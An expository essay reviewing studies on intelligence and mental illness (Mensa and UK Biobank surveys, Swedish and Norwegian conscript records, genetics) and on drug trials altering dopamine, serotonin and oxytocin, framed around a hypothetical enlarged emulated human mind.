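Most of these studies use IQ, a score on a set of reasoning and vocabulary tests. The average score is 100, about two-thirds of people score between 85 and 115, and about 2 per cent score above 130.

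Psychiatric diagnoses match the four tests of stability only roughly. Schizophrenia comes closest to a loss of contact with reality, since people with it may hear voices or hold beliefs that don't change with evidence. Bipolar disorder affects whether goals last. In a manic episode a person may hardly sleep, spend their savings and start several businesses, and in a depressive episode the same person may want almost nothing. Anxiety can make someone miserable without making their mind less coherent.

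### Two surveys with opposite answers

Karpinski, Kinase Kolb and colleagues (2018), in *High intelligence*, surveyed members of American Mensa, a society for people who have scored in the top 2 per cent on an approved test. Mensa sent the questionnaire to about 20,000 members who had agreed to take part in research, and 3,715 completed enough of it to be included. Nearly 27 per cent reported a diagnosed mood disorder, compared with 9.5 per cent of the US population. The figures for anxiety disorders were 20 and 10.9 per cent.

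Karpinski and colleagues propose that very intelligent people react more strongly to everything. They suggest that even a clothing tag or a common noise may hurt, and that the constant low-level stress wears down mood and the immune system. If they are right, the nurse's copy could suffer the same stress, since it would notice far more than the nurse did.

Williams, Peyre and colleagues (2022), in *High intelligence is not associated with a greater propensity for mental health*, found nearly the opposite. They used data from the UK Biobank, a health study of more than 500,000 volunteers that gave its own cognitive tests. They compared 16,137 people who scored at least two standard deviations above the British average (an IQ of about 130) with 236,273 people in the broad middle of the range, and defined each illness the same way for both groups. The high scorers had 31 per cent lower odds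 of general anxiety and 33 per cent lower odds of post-traumatic stress disorder. They were also slightly less neurotic and less likely to feel isolated. No mental disorder was significantly more common among them.

One of the smaller results concerns motivation. The high scorers were more likely to have tried cannabis, but no more likely to have used it over 100 times. They seem to have been more curious without being more prone to forming a habit.

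The Mensa survey had no comparison group of its own, and the national figures are a poor substitute. The national figure for depression counts people who had an episode within a year, whereas Mensa members could report a diagnosis from long ago. The mismatch is worst for Asperger's syndrome, an older diagnosis for some autistic people. Members who had it or suspected they had it made up 5.8 per cent of the sample, 223 times the national rate, which counts only formal diagnoses. When Karpinski and colleagues compared diagnosed autism of all kinds, the rates were 1.2 per cent in Mensa and 1 per cent nationally.

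The UK Biobank has a different weakness, because seriously ill people rarely volunteer for it. *A cross-disorder PRS-pheWAS of 5 major psychiatric disorders in UK Biobank* counted only 132 people who reported schizophrenia among 334,976 participants, or about one in 2,500. Doctors eventually diagnosed it in about one in 120 Swedish conscripts. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that they had too few cases of schizophrenia and bipolar disorder for reliable results, so their study is reassuring mainly about milder conditions.

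### How a sample can create an association

People don't join Mensa at random. Williams and colleagues point out that children often take an IQ test because a parent or teacher has noticed a problem. An adult who feels out of place may also have more reason to look for a society of similar people, and someone with depression may be keener to answer a survey about it.

The table uses invented numbers to show how much difference this could make. In it, 10 per cent of people are depressed at every level of intelligence, so intelligence has no effect on depression.

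| | Depressed | Not depressed | Share depressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All highly intelligent people | 2,000 | 18,000 | 10% |
| Those who join the society (10% of the depressed, 5% of the others) | 200 | 900 | 18% |
| Those who answer the survey (30% of depressed members, 20% of the others) | 60 | 180 | 25% |

A researcher who compared the 25 per cent in the last row with the national 10 per cent would wrongly conclude that intelligence multiplies the risk of depression by 2.5. A larger survey would make this estimate more precise but wouldn't correct the error.

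The example shows that modest differences in who joins and who answers are enough to produce a result about as large as the Mensa one, though it doesn't prove that the Mensa result arose this way. Selection could also make high intelligence look protective when it wasn't, if illness kept intelligent people out of the UK Biobank more than it kept out others. The best evidence therefore comes from studies that people had little choice about joining.

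### Schizophrenia and the records of conscripts

Military conscription makes it possible to study intelligence and mental illness across a population, because nearly every young man had to take an intelligence test. In *Cognitive Abilities and Educational Attainment as Antecedents of Mental Disorders*, Nordmo, Sunde and colleagues (2025) followed 272,351 Norwegian men born in the 1970s, about 96 per cent of those eligible. The army had sorted their scores into nine bands. Between the ages of 36 and 40, 30 per cent of the men in the lowest band received at least one mental health diagnosis from a primary care doctor, compared with 10 per cent in the highest band, roughly the top 4 per cent of scores.

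Nordmo and colleagues also compared brothers, who usually share a home and parents. Among all the men, each step up the nine intelligence bands multiplied the odds of a diagnosis by 0.84. Between brothers the multiplier was 0.90, so family background explains some of the association but not all of it. Intelligent men may also be less willing to see a doctor, which would make them look healthier than they are.

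The psychiatrist Kenneth Kendler and his colleagues report in *IQ and Schizophrenia in a Swedish National Sample* (2015) that the risk of schizophrenia fell steeply and steadily as IQ rose among 1,204,983 Swedish men. They looked for a rise in risk among the most intelligent men, but Kendler told VCU News (2014) that "we show no such trend".

*Systemic inflammation and intelligence in early adulthood and subsequent risk of schizophrenia* gives figures for 638,213 Swedish men, of whom 0.85 per cent developed schizophrenia. Each extra IQ point multiplied the risk by 0.961. Over 15 points that comes to

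0.961¹⁵ ≈ 0.55

so a man with an IQ of 115 had a little over half the risk of a man with an IQ of 100.

The risk of schizophrenia falls as IQ rises, but the decline may stop at high IQs. *A quantitative meta-analysis of population-based studies of premorbid intelligence and schizophrenia* combines five cohorts and uses people with IQs of 100 to 115 as its baseline. The odds of schizophrenia were 4.78 times as high for people with IQs below 70 and 0.55 times as high for those between 115 and 130. Above 130 they were 0.61 times as high, but with so few cases that the true figure could be anywhere from 0.29 to 1.29. The data are therefore consistent with a continuing decline, a flat line, or a slight rise above 130.

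Whatever disturbs a child's brain development may both lower their test scores and raise their risk of schizophrenia years later, so these results don't show that intelligence itself protects people. Another study by Kendler's group supports this developmental explanation. According to VCU News (2016), a person of average intelligence from a brilliant family has almost three times the usual risk, while a very intelligent person from an average family has about half. If IQ alone mattered, the person of average intelligence would have an average risk. The higher risk suggests that something stopped them from developing as the rest of their family did.

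However, intelligence may help protect people who carry a genetic risk. The Brain and Behavior Research Foundation's *IQ Study Finds Environmental and Genetic Factors in Schizophrenia Risk* reports that, among the 1.2 million conscripts, a genetic susceptibility to schizophrenia did much more harm to men with low IQs than to men with high ones. Perhaps a more capable mind is better at noticing that a strange belief doesn't fit the evidence. Or the high scorers may have had healthier brains in other ways. The nurse's copy would benefit if the first explanation is right, but not necessarily if the second is, because enlarging a cortex doesn't repair its faults.

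### Why bipolar disorder is in dispute

Bipolar disorder is the one serious mental illness for which several good studies suggest a higher risk among the most intelligent people. In *Excellent school performance at age 16 and risk of adult bipolar disorder*, MacCabe, Lambe and colleagues (2010) followed 713,876 Swedish pupils to an average age of about 26 and counted those who were hospitalised with bipolar disorder. Pupils whose grades were more than two standard deviations above average had 3.8 times the risk of pupils with average grades. Adjusting for parents' education and other background factors reduced this to 3.3 times. Pupils with very poor grades also had about twice the usual risk.

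The absolute risks were small. Of the 9,427 best pupils, 12 entered hospital, or about 13 in 10,000, compared with 3.5 in 10,000 average pupils. At the average pupils' rate, about three of the best pupils would have entered hospital. The increase appeared only in boys, but there were too few cases to tell whether the sexes really differed.

Early mania might improve a pupil's grades, since a mildly manic teenager may have unusual energy and need little sleep. To check this, MacCabe and colleagues excluded people who fell ill within two years of the exams, which made little difference. When they excluded those who fell ill within three years, the best pupils had only 1.35 times the usual risk, but this removed nearly a third of the cases and made the estimate very uncertain. Psychiatrists who associate bipolar disorder with brilliance may also be more likely to diagnose it in a patient who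 seems clever.

School grades reflect effort as well as intelligence, so a study that uses intelligence test scores should be more informative. In *Is bipolar disorder more common in highly intelligent people?*, Gale, Batty and colleagues (2013) followed 1,049,607 Swedish conscripts for an average of 22.6 years. Hospitals diagnosed bipolar disorder in 3,174 of them. The share diagnosed fell from 0.54 per cent in the lowest of nine IQ bands to 0.24 per cent in the highest, the opposite of what MacCabe and colleagues found for grades.

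Gale and colleagues looked separately at 1,079 men with "pure" bipolar disorder, meaning no other psychiatric diagnosis except perhaps depression. In this group, risk rose slightly at the top of the range. Men with the best vocabulary scores had 1.34 times the risk of average men, or about 15 cases in 10,000 instead of 10. The top band for overall IQ had 1.03 times the average risk, which is no real difference. When Gale and colleagues also excluded men diagnosed separately with depression, the top band had 24 per cent more risk than average and the lowest band had 56 per cent more.

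I think the way they sorted the cases could explain much of this. Intelligent men have fewer psychiatric conditions, so an intelligent man with bipolar disorder is more likely to have no other diagnosis and count as a pure case. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 30 men in 10,000 develop bipolar disorder in every intelligence band. If 22 of the 30 have another diagnosis in the lowest band and 17 in the highest, the pure cases rise from 8 to 13, although intelligence has no effect on the overall rate of bipolar disorder. The real data show such a shift, with pure cases rising from 26 per cent of bipolar cases in the lowest band to 45 per cent in the highest.

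In *Childhood IQ and risk of bipolar disorder in adulthood*, Smith, Anderson and colleagues (2015) measured manic features, a milder outcome than a bipolar diagnosis. They had IQ scores from age 8 for 1,881 young people in the west of England, who at 22 or 23 filled in a checklist about periods of high mood, energy and activity. Average childhood IQ was 110 in the tenth with the most manic features and 101 in the tenth with the fewest. The correlation was 0.159, so IQ accounted for about 2.5 per cent of the variation in manic features.

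A high score on this checklist doesn't mean someone is ill, and many people would welcome more energy. The trend also came largely from children with low IQs, who later reported few manic features. Children with IQs above 130 later scored only about 2 points higher on a 100-point scale than those with average IQs. The people who replied also differed from the original group, with a larger share of women and an average IQ of 109 rather than 102.

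Reviewers disagree about how intelligence relates to bipolar disorder. *Impact of cognitive reserve on bipolar disorder* links high IQ before the illness to its onset. It relies partly on a New Zealand birth cohort in which, as Smith and colleagues point out, only eight people developed mania. *Causal associations of intelligence with schizophrenia and bipolar disorder* (Ohi, Takai and colleagues, 2021) starts from the opposite view, that people with higher intelligence are less likely to have either illness. In Nordmo's Norwegian data, which include patients never admitted to hospital, intelligence test scores were only weakly associated with bipolar disorder, with higher-scoring men tending to have a lower risk.

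The studies also differ on parents' education. The patients in MacCabe's study had unusually well-educated parents. *Somatic morbidity in bipolar disorders* covers nearly eight million people, including 61,071 with bipolar disorder. In that study, 34 per cent of patients had a university-educated parent, compared with 40 per cent of everyone else.

Bipolar disorder may still be slightly more common among very able people, especially those with strong verbal skills. For the nurse's copy, this would be the most worrying pattern in these studies, because mania involves high drive and little sleep, and the engineers have given the copy more dopamine and no need for sleep. But even on MacCabe's figures, more than 99.8 per cent of the best pupils were not admitted to hospital for bipolar disorder during the study.

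### Genes that pull in both directions

Geneticists can study the question without waiting for people to fall ill. Thousands of common gene variants each have a tiny effect on intelligence, and thousands affect the risk of a psychiatric condition. A genetic correlation measures whether the same variants tend to raise both. If variant i changes intelligence by aᵢ and the risk of an illness by bᵢ, the correlation is roughly

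r = Σaᵢbᵢ / √(Σaᵢ² × Σbᵢ²)

The genetic correlation between two traits is 1 if genetic variants' effects on them always match, −1 if the effects are always opposite, and 0 if they cancel out. In large studies, the genetic correlation with intelligence is about −0.2 for schizophrenia, close to 0 for bipolar disorder and about +0.2 for autism.

An illness and intelligence can share many genetic variants and still have a genetic correlation near zero. Suppose 100 variants all raise the risk of an illness by the same amount. If 50 of them also raise intelligence and the other 50 lower it by the same amount, the correlation is exactly zero, even though every variant affects both traits. If 40 of these risk-raising variants raise intelligence and 60 lower it, the correlation is (40 − 60)/100 = −0.2, about the value for schizophrenia.

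In 2020, Olav Smeland and colleagues looked for places in the genome that affect both intelligence and either schizophrenia or bipolar disorder. They found 75 for schizophrenia, and at 61 of them the variant that raised the risk was associated with poorer cognitive performance. They found 12 for bipolar disorder, and at 9 of them the variant that raised the risk was associated with better performance. The overall correlation between bipolar disorder and intelligence is close to zero because thousands of weaker variants also contribute to it.

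*Splitting schizophrenia*, a 2026 genetic study, helps to explain why schizophrenia and bipolar disorder differ even though they share many genes. It separates the genetic risk that schizophrenia shares with other psychosis from the risk specific to schizophrenia. The study uses Mendelian randomisation, which treats genetic variants linked to IQ as a rough natural experiment because people inherit their variants more or less by chance. Higher IQ was linked to lower odds of the schizophrenia-specific part (odds ratio 0.53), but IQ had no significant link with the shared part or with bipolar disorder.

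This method works only if the variants affect the illness solely through IQ, an assumption that variants with mixed effects may violate. Education also complicates the interpretation. *Genetically predicted education attainment in relation to somatic and mental health* reports that genes for intelligence were linked to several conditions, including obsessive-compulsive disorder, anorexia and insomnia, but only the link with schizophrenia remained after adjusting for education.

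Autism shows how common and rare variants can have opposite effects. Karpinski and colleagues cite a study of 9,863 people from the general population, in which those with more of the common variants linked to autism did slightly better on tests of memory, vocabulary and verbal fluency. Yet many autistic people have intellectual disabilities, often because of rare mutations with large effects. The average IQ of autistic people therefore says little about what the common variants do. (These variants are a different matter from the brain overgrowth found in a minority of autistic children.)

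Many genetic variants raise intelligence without raising the risk of mental illness, so greater intelligence doesn't have to bring a greater risk. But some variants raise both, so engineers can't assume that a particular way of making a mind more intelligent is safe just because the average effect on risk is near zero.

### Did the whole species pay?

The University of Glasgow's *Scientists discover link between childhood IQ and bipolar disorder* (2015) announced Smith's results and suggested that mood disorders may be a trade-off for human intelligence and creativity. Gale and colleagues similarly suggest that a link with high intelligence might help explain why bipolar disorder has persisted through human history.

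Cohort studies can test whether cleverer people have a higher risk of mental illness than other people. A separate claim, easily confused with this one, is that all humans have a higher risk than their ape ancestors did, because of changes that made the whole species intelligent. Comparing people with one another can't test this second claim, because everyone would share the added risk. Similarly, walking upright may have given our species bad backs, but people who walk well don't have worse backs than people who walk badly. A species-wide risk of mental illness would also be the sort of hidden drawback that the Algernon principle predicts.

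Martijn van den Heuvel and colleagues (2019) compared brain scans of humans and chimpanzees and identified connections that seem to have changed during human evolution. These overlapped with the connections altered in people with schizophrenia more than chance would explain. The result held in three further groups of patients, but the researchers found no such overlap for seven other psychiatric and neurological disorders, including depression.

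This is suggestive, but the scans can't show that the new wiring causes schizophrenia, because antipsychotic drugs and years of illness may also alter a patient's connections. Chimpanzees have been evolving for as long as we have, so a difference between the species could have arisen in chimpanzees rather than humans. Van den Heuvel and colleagues partly addressed this by adding macaques to the comparison. The biggest gap is that nobody knows how often chimpanzees have anything like schizophrenia, because they can't report symptoms such as hearing voices.

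Alexander Starr and Hunter Fraser (2025) made a similar case for autism. Using data on gene activity in more than a million neurons from six mammal species, they found that common types of neuron usually evolve slowly. But one of the most common types in the human cortex, which connects different parts of the cortex, changed unusually fast in the human lineage, and many genes linked to autism became less active in these cells. Starr and Fraser think natural selection favoured the change because it helped our ancestors in some way, but that it also left the cells more sensitive to disturbance.

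An invented example shows how that might work. Suppose a neuron needs 40 units of some protein to work well, and an ape's neuron makes 100 while a human's makes 60. A mutation that halves production leaves the ape's neuron with 50 units, which is still enough, but the human's with 30, which is too few.

Nobody has identified the benefit that Starr and Fraser propose, and nobody has measured how common autism is in apes. Lower gene activity doesn't prove that neurons have less margin for error. Even if Starr and Fraser are right, the downside would be greater variety among human minds and more disability for some people, not a loss of psychological coherence.

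If van den Heuvel and colleagues are right, engineers have reason to worry about new wiring rather than high intelligence. Some people develop schizophrenia even though human wiring has gone through natural selection, and the copy's new wiring has not.

### Beyond the top of the scale

The data from the cohort studies stop far below the intelligence of a mind like the copy's. The Swedish army put every man with an IQ of about 125 or more into a single band. In a million men, only about 32 would score above 160, and at the average rate of bipolar disorder we would expect 0.1 cases among them. No national register is large enough to show whether people this intelligent are mentally stable.

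The difference in anatomy is larger still. Across people, brain volume has a correlation of about 0.25 with test scores and a standard deviation of roughly 10 per cent. An IQ of 130 is two standard deviations above average, so we would expect someone with that IQ to have a brain about 5 per cent larger than average (2 × 0.25 × 10), whereas the copy's cortex is 900 per cent larger than the nurse's.

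The Swedish trend cannot give a believable estimate of schizophrenia risk at an IQ of 300. IQ ranks people against one another, so a score of 300 has no clear meaning, and the decline in risk may already stop near 130. If the trend did continue that far, each of the 200 extra points would multiply the risk by 0.961, reducing it from 0.85 per cent to about 3 in a million.

There is also reason to expect that the trend would not hold for brains with an enlarged cortex. Differences in human intelligence may partly reflect how well each brain developed, with fewer harmful mutations, infections and injuries among the people with the highest scores. If so, the high-scoring conscripts had especially good examples of the ordinary human brain. Their good health would then be evidence about the effects of developing that design well, rather than the effects of changing it by enlarging the cortex.

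Human height illustrates how a harmless trend can turn bad at an extreme. People who are 190 centimetres tall get around about as well as people who are 170, so a survey of ordinary tall people would not have predicted the difficulties of Robert Wadlow, the tallest man on record. He reached 272 centimetres because of an overactive gland, needed braces to walk, and died at 22.

The population studies nevertheless count against the simplest pessimistic theory, that each increase in intelligence brings a little more instability. If that were true, data from a million conscripts should have shown it, at least for schizophrenia, but the risk of schizophrenia fell as intelligence rose. Instability could still begin at some point beyond the human range, or come from size and altered proportions rather than from ability. A threshold would make gradual testing less reassuring, because copies with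 1.2 or 1.5 times the nurse's cortex could all be sane even if a copy with ten times the cortex would not be.

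## Drug trials that shift dopamine, serotonin and other neuromodulators

A drug trial changes the chemistry of an adult brain that already has its memories and attachments. This is closer to what the engineers did to the nurse's copy than population studies are, since those compare people whose brains have always differed. The best trials randomly assign volunteers to the drug or a placebo, and neither the volunteers nor the experimenters know who took which until the end.

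### Dopamine and the price of time

Niv, Daw and colleagues (2006), in *Tonic dopamine*, work out why a brain might need its tonic dopamine level to track the average rate of reward. An animal has to choose how fast to do something as well as what to do. Hurrying takes energy, but an animal that dawdles misses rewards it could have collected in the meantime. If an action takes τ seconds, the two costs add up to

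cost = C/τ + Rτ

Here C measures how tiring it is to hurry, and R is the average reward per second. The cost is lowest when

τ = √(C/R)

Suppose a rat is pressing a lever for food, with C at 8 and R at 2. The best duration for a press is 2 seconds, which has a cost of 8. Durations of 1 second and 4 seconds both have a cost of 10. If food becomes four times as plentiful, R rises to 8 and the best duration falls to 1 second.

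If tonic dopamine carries the value of R, a drug that raises it should make an animal act as if its surroundings were richer than they are. A rat with a signal of 8 and a true reward rate of 2 would press once a second and lose 10 on each press instead of 8. R affects every action the same way, so the rat would also groom itself faster. Niv and colleagues use this to explain why hungry rats do everything faster, including things that bring no food.

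The theory separates this immediate effect on effort from a slower effect on learning. In one experiment, rats could climb a barrier to reach four food pellets or get one pellet without climbing. Hungry rats usually climbed, but after losing dopamine in part of the striatum they settled for the single pellet. Niv and colleagues suggest that the lower tonic dopamine level slows the rats immediately, while weaker dopamine bursts change their choice. The weaker bursts might teach a rat to value four pellets as if they were two, and one as if it were half. The difference would then shrink from 3 pellets to 1.5, which may not be worth the climb. Because this learning takes time, the theory predicts that on the first trial after the dopamine loss, a rat will still choose the barrier but reach it more slowly.

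The nurse's copy could show the same delay in the other direction. On the first day she might only work faster, and her choices might shift over the following weeks.

Tests in people give the theory mixed support. *What Can Reinforcement Learning Models of Dopamine and Serotonin Tell Us* describes an experiment by Beierholm and colleagues in which people responded faster when rewards had been more frequent. Levodopa, which the brain converts into dopamine, strengthened this relationship. But in *Dopamine Manipulation Affects Response Vigor Independently of Opportunity Cost* (2016), levodopa made people exert more force only when the extra force earned more money, not when it saved time. Dopamine may therefore change how much effort a reward seems worth, rather than how much reward a delay seems to forfeit.

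### The same dose, opposite effects

People respond very differently to dopamine drugs. Cools and D'Esposito (2011), in *Inverted-U shaped dopamine actions on human working memory and cognitive control*, attribute some of this variation to an optimum level of dopamine, above and below which thinking gets worse. A graph of performance against dopamine then looks like an upside-down U.

Suppose a person's score on a memory test is 100 − 2(d − 10)², where d is their dopamine level. A drug that increases d by 3 would raise the score of someone at level 6 from 68 to 98 and lower the score of someone at level 10 from 100 to 82. The average change is a gain of 6 points, so a trial that reports only the average could miss both a large benefit and a large harm.

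However, the curve is a rough guide. *Quantifying the inverted U* (2022), a meta-analysis of prefrontal dopamine and working memory, found the expected shape, but dopamine levels explained only about a tenth of the variation in results. Some abilities may not follow the curve at all. In *Prefrontal dopamine and behavioral flexibility* (2013), Floresco reports that switching from one rule to another depends on two types of dopamine receptor, and that overstimulating them doesn't seem to impair this switching. He suggests replacing the single curve with a family of curves.

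If so, engineers who adjusted the copy's dopamine to optimize her memory could make her worse at something else. They also couldn't rely on published human values, because the best level for a human cortex may not be the best for one ten times as large.

### Serotonin and harm

Some of the clearest evidence that chemistry affects moral choices comes from the ultimatum game. One player proposes how to split some money, and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the second player rejects it, both get nothing. In *Serotonin modulates behavioral reactions to unfairness*, Crockett, Clark and colleagues (2008) found that lowering people's serotonin made them reject more unfair offers, without changing their mood or their judgements of fairness.

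In *Serotonin selectively influences moral judgment and behavior through effects on harm aversion*, Crockett, Clark and colleagues (2010) then raised serotonin and found the reverse. On separate occasions, their 24 volunteers took the antidepressant citalopram, a drug that raises noradrenaline, and a placebo. On citalopram, they rejected fewer unfair offers. They were also less likely to approve of harming one person to save several others, but only when the harm was emotionally vivid. Both effects were stronger in people with more empathy.

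Those moral dilemmas were hypothetical, and *Normal Human Variation* warns against inferring too much from them. A person who wouldn't push a stranger off a bridge in a thought experiment might still tackle a hijacker.

In *Dissociable Effects of Serotonin and Dopamine on the Valuation of Harm*, Crockett, Siegel and colleagues (2015) used real money and real electric shocks. Each volunteer made 172 choices between a smaller profit with fewer shocks and a larger profit with more. The volunteer always kept the money, but in half the choices a stranger would get the shocks instead of the volunteer. At the end, a computer picked one choice and the experimenters carried out only that one, so any choice could have real consequences.

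In one experiment, 89 people took either 30 milligrams of citalopram or a placebo. People on the placebo required 35 pence for each extra shock to themselves and 44 pence for each extra shock to a stranger. Those on citalopram required 60 pence and 73 pence, about 70 per cent more, although the effects were only about half a standard deviation because people varied so much. Citalopram didn't change how much pain people could stand. Nor did it simply make them slower to press a key, because in half the choices pressing the key reduced the number of shocks.

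Another 86 people took either 150 milligrams of levodopa or a placebo. People on the placebo were more reluctant to shock the stranger than themselves, as in earlier experiments, but people on levodopa showed no clear difference. They gave the stranger about ten more shocks over the whole experiment than people on the placebo did. This evidence is weaker than that for citalopram. The main result had a p-value of 0.040, and a direct comparison didn't establish that the two drugs differed in their effect on people's greater reluctance to shock the stranger.

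### What changed in the volunteers?

It's tempting to conclude that citalopram makes people care more about pain. But the model that Crockett and colleagues fitted to the choices gives pain and money a combined weight of 1:

value of a choice = (1 − κ) × extra money − κ × extra shocks

(The full model also allows for people's greater sensitivity to losses.) A larger κ means that pain counts for more relative to money, so a person who cares more about pain or less about money will have a larger κ. Losing interest in money would raise the price people put on everybody's pain, and that price did rise.

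The levodopa result is also ambiguous. People on the placebo took longer over choices that affected the stranger, and levodopa reduced this hesitation. Crockett and colleagues suggest that people are cautious with strangers partly because they don't know how much a shock will hurt them. If dopamine makes people more confident in their guesses, levodopa may have made them less cautious without making them care less about the stranger. The nurse's copy might likewise treat her sister worse because she is too sure she knows what her sister wants, even if she loves her as much as before.

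Dopamine may also affect how people judge others. In *Dopamine manipulations modulate paranoid social inferences in healthy people*, volunteers watched partners divide money and rated whether each partner meant to harm them. Haloperidol, which blocks dopamine receptors, made them less suspicious of unfair partners. Levodopa, which raises dopamine, didn't make them more suspicious, and it made them slightly less suspicious of fair partners. This bears on the copy's contact with reality, since the haloperidol result alone might suggest that more dopamine would make the copy more suspicious.

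### Dopamine and sharing

A different dopamine drug made people more concerned about equality. Sáez, Zhu and colleagues (2015), in *Dopamine Modulates Egalitarian Behavior in Humans*, gave 35 volunteers 200 milligrams of tolcapone on one visit and a placebo on another. Tolcapone slows the breakdown of dopamine, mainly in the frontal cortex. The volunteers then divided tokens between themselves and a stranger, who had no say. The tokens were sometimes worth up to three times as much to one person as to the other, so the experimenters could distinguish generosity from a wish for equal outcomes.

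Tolcapone did not significantly change how much money people gave away, but the average gap between the two payments fell by about 8 per cent, from $87.08 to $80.16. People narrowed the gap both when they were ahead and when they were behind.

The experimenters also estimated that each dollar people were ahead felt like losing 39 cents on the placebo and 49 cents on tolcapone. If a token is worth the same to both people, giving away a dollar narrows the gap by two dollars, which feels like gaining 2 × 0.39 = 78 cents on the placebo and 98 cents on tolcapone. The drug would therefore bring a typical volunteer almost to the point where sharing feels worth the dollar given up.

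At this dose, tolcapone shifted people's choices slightly, but individual differences were much larger than the drug's effect. A person's average gap on the placebo accounted for 94 per cent of the variation in the gaps on tolcapone, so people who shared unequally on one visit mostly did so on the other.

Other dopamine drugs had different effects on sharing. The table combines results from *Toward a Unifying Account of Dopamine's Role in Cost-Benefit Decision Making* and *Reckless Generosity, Parkinson's Disease and Dopamine*. The pramipexole trial is from *Enhancement in dopamine reduces generous behaviour in women* (Oroz Artigas, Liu and colleagues, 2019).

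| Drug | Main action | Effect on sharing |
|---|---|---|
| Levodopa | Supplies the raw material for dopamine | More selfish choices |
| Methylphenidate | Slows the removal of dopamine | No significant effect |
| Tolcapone | Slows the breakdown of dopamine | Similar amounts given, but more equal outcomes |
| Pramipexole | Imitates dopamine at its receptors | Women gave less to people close to them and more to distant people |
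| Amisulpride | Blocks dopamine receptors | Women gave less to people close to them, and men gave more |

Sáez and colleagues offer an explanation for the difference between the first and third rows. Levodopa strengthens both the tonic level and the phasic bursts, and larger bursts may make a person's own reward stand out. Tolcapone raises the tonic level and may weaken the bursts. If they are right, engineers who want a kinder copy can't simply turn dopamine up or down, because the result depends on where and how they do it.

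### Weeks of treatment

A single dose wears off within hours or days, so trials of longer treatment are a better guide to lasting change. In 2009, Tony Tang and colleagues compared the antidepressant paroxetine, a placebo and cognitive therapy in 240 people with depression. People on paroxetine became less neurotic (less prone to worry and distress) and more extraverted. Their neuroticism fell 6.8 times as much as that of people whose depression improved equally on the placebo, and their extraversion rose 3.5 times as much.

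This suggests that the drug affects personality directly, not only by relieving depression. But the measurements came from questionnaires, and depressed people may find it hard to describe what they are usually like. An earlier trial by Brian Knutson and colleagues avoided that problem by giving paroxetine to healthy volunteers for four weeks. They became less hostile and more cooperative than volunteers on a placebo, so such a change can occur without depression.

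Christelle Langley and colleagues (2023) looked for drawbacks of escitalopram, a close relative of citalopram, by giving 66 healthy volunteers either the drug or a placebo for at least three weeks. Memory and attention stayed much the same. But those on escitalopram responded less to feedback in a task where they had to use it to learn which of two options was better, and where the better option later changed.

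A common model of such choices shows what this means. If option A seems better than option B by an amount D, the chance of choosing A is

1 / (1 + e^(−ρD))

where ρ is the person's sensitivity to reward. When D is 1, a person with a ρ of 3 chooses A about 95 per cent of the time. If ρ falls to 1.5, that drops to 82 per cent. The person still prefers A but follows the preference less reliably.

Many patients on these drugs complain that their emotions feel blunted, and lower sensitivity to reward may be part of the reason. Lower sensitivity to reward would also fit the less flattering interpretation of the shock experiment, which is that people on citalopram cared less about money. Engineers who raised the copy's serotonin to make her gentler might also make her less interested in everything, including her sister.

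### Psilocybin and lasting change

Psilocybin, the active ingredient of magic mushrooms, stimulates a type of serotonin receptor for a few hours, but some people report changes that last for months. In 2011, Katherine MacLean and colleagues reported that 52 volunteers became more open to new ideas and experiences after a high dose. The increase occurred mainly in those who had a mystical experience, and partly lasted more than a year in that group. However, the volunteers had chosen to take part in a psychedelic study, and the researchers compared their scores with their own earlier scores.

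Brandon Weiss and colleagues measured personality in 59 people with depression, who received either psilocybin or six weeks of escitalopram, along with psychological support. Both groups became less neurotic, and their personality changes did not differ significantly. Recovery from depression or the support itself might explain much of the change.

The evidence on beliefs also conflicts. Christopher Timmermann and colleagues (2021) surveyed people before and after psychedelic ceremonies and found them less inclined afterward to think that everything is physical. But when Sandeep Nayak and colleagues followed people who were planning to take psilocybin, hardly any switched between calling themselves atheists and believers. In a 2025 trial with 29 members of the clergy, those who had taken psilocybin reported more positive changes in their religious attitudes and practice than those still waiting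 for it. However, they knew what they had taken, and people who volunteer for such a trial may hope to change.

Psilocybin leaves the body within about a day, so any lasting change must come from learning or rewiring in the brain. Returning every chemical in the nurse's copy to its original level might therefore not restore her original motives, but loading the stored backup would.

### The warning from oxytocin

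In 2005, Michael Kosfeld and colleagues reported that a nasal spray of oxytocin, a hormone involved in birth and bonding, made people more trusting. In their experiment, an investor could send money to a stranger, the experimenters tripled the amount sent, and the stranger decided how much to return. Of the 29 investors given oxytocin, 13 sent the maximum, compared with 6 of the 29 given a placebo. Oxytocin made no difference when a random process replaced the stranger, so it seemed to affect trust rather than a general willingness to take risks.

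The difference was 24 percentage points, but with so few people the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 1 to 47 points. Carolyn Declerck and colleagues (2020) published their plan and then repeated the experiment with 677 men, enough to measure the difference to within about 7 points. They found no overall effect on trust. Ernst Fehr, who had worked on the original study, co-wrote the replication.

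Declerck and colleagues did see a hint that oxytocin might increase trust in people who are not very trusting to begin with, but this needs confirming in another study. *The role of oxytocin in delay of gratification and flexibility* reports that oxytocin made people dislike having more than someone else, but did not make them dislike having less. This finding should also be tested in a similarly large study before anyone builds on it.

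Several of the dopamine results also need replication. The levodopa experiment tested 86 people and its result was near the usual threshold for significance, much like the original oxytocin study. The case for serotonin is stronger, because raising and lowering it moved people's reactions to unfair offers in opposite directions, and citalopram increased the aversion to harm in two different tasks. But the same researcher led all three experiments, and replication by independent teams would make the case more convincing.

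### Value, effort or learning

A person who works harder for the same thing, or learns about it more slowly, hasn't necessarily changed what they value. Tonic dopamine's effects on speed look mainly like changes in effort. The rats that stopped climbing the barrier may have changed through learning, and escitalopram changed how strongly people responded to what they had learned. Citalopram and tolcapone come closest to changing values, since people taking them made different trade-offs in tasks with nothing new to learn.

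Values, effort and learning are harder to separate over time. Someone who puts less effort into seeing her sister will see her less often and have fewer chances to renew the attachment. *Differential, but not opponent, effects of l-DOPA and citalopram on action learning*, a study of 90 volunteers, also shows how one drug can affect several processes. Levodopa weakened the usual tendency to learn to act for rewards and to hold back to avoid punishments. An engineer who saw only the final choices could not tell whether the copy's values, effort or learning had changed, and each would need a different repair.

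### A dose with no body to limit it

These trials used doses that a healthy body can tolerate. Two volunteers dropped out of the citalopram experiment because of side effects, and Sáez and colleagues tested people's livers before giving them tolcapone. A software brain has no liver to damage, and its engineers could leave out nausea, so nothing physical would stop them from raising its dopamine to ten times the normal level. It isn't safe to extrapolate from the trials to that level, because under the inverted U a small increase can help while a larger one does harm.

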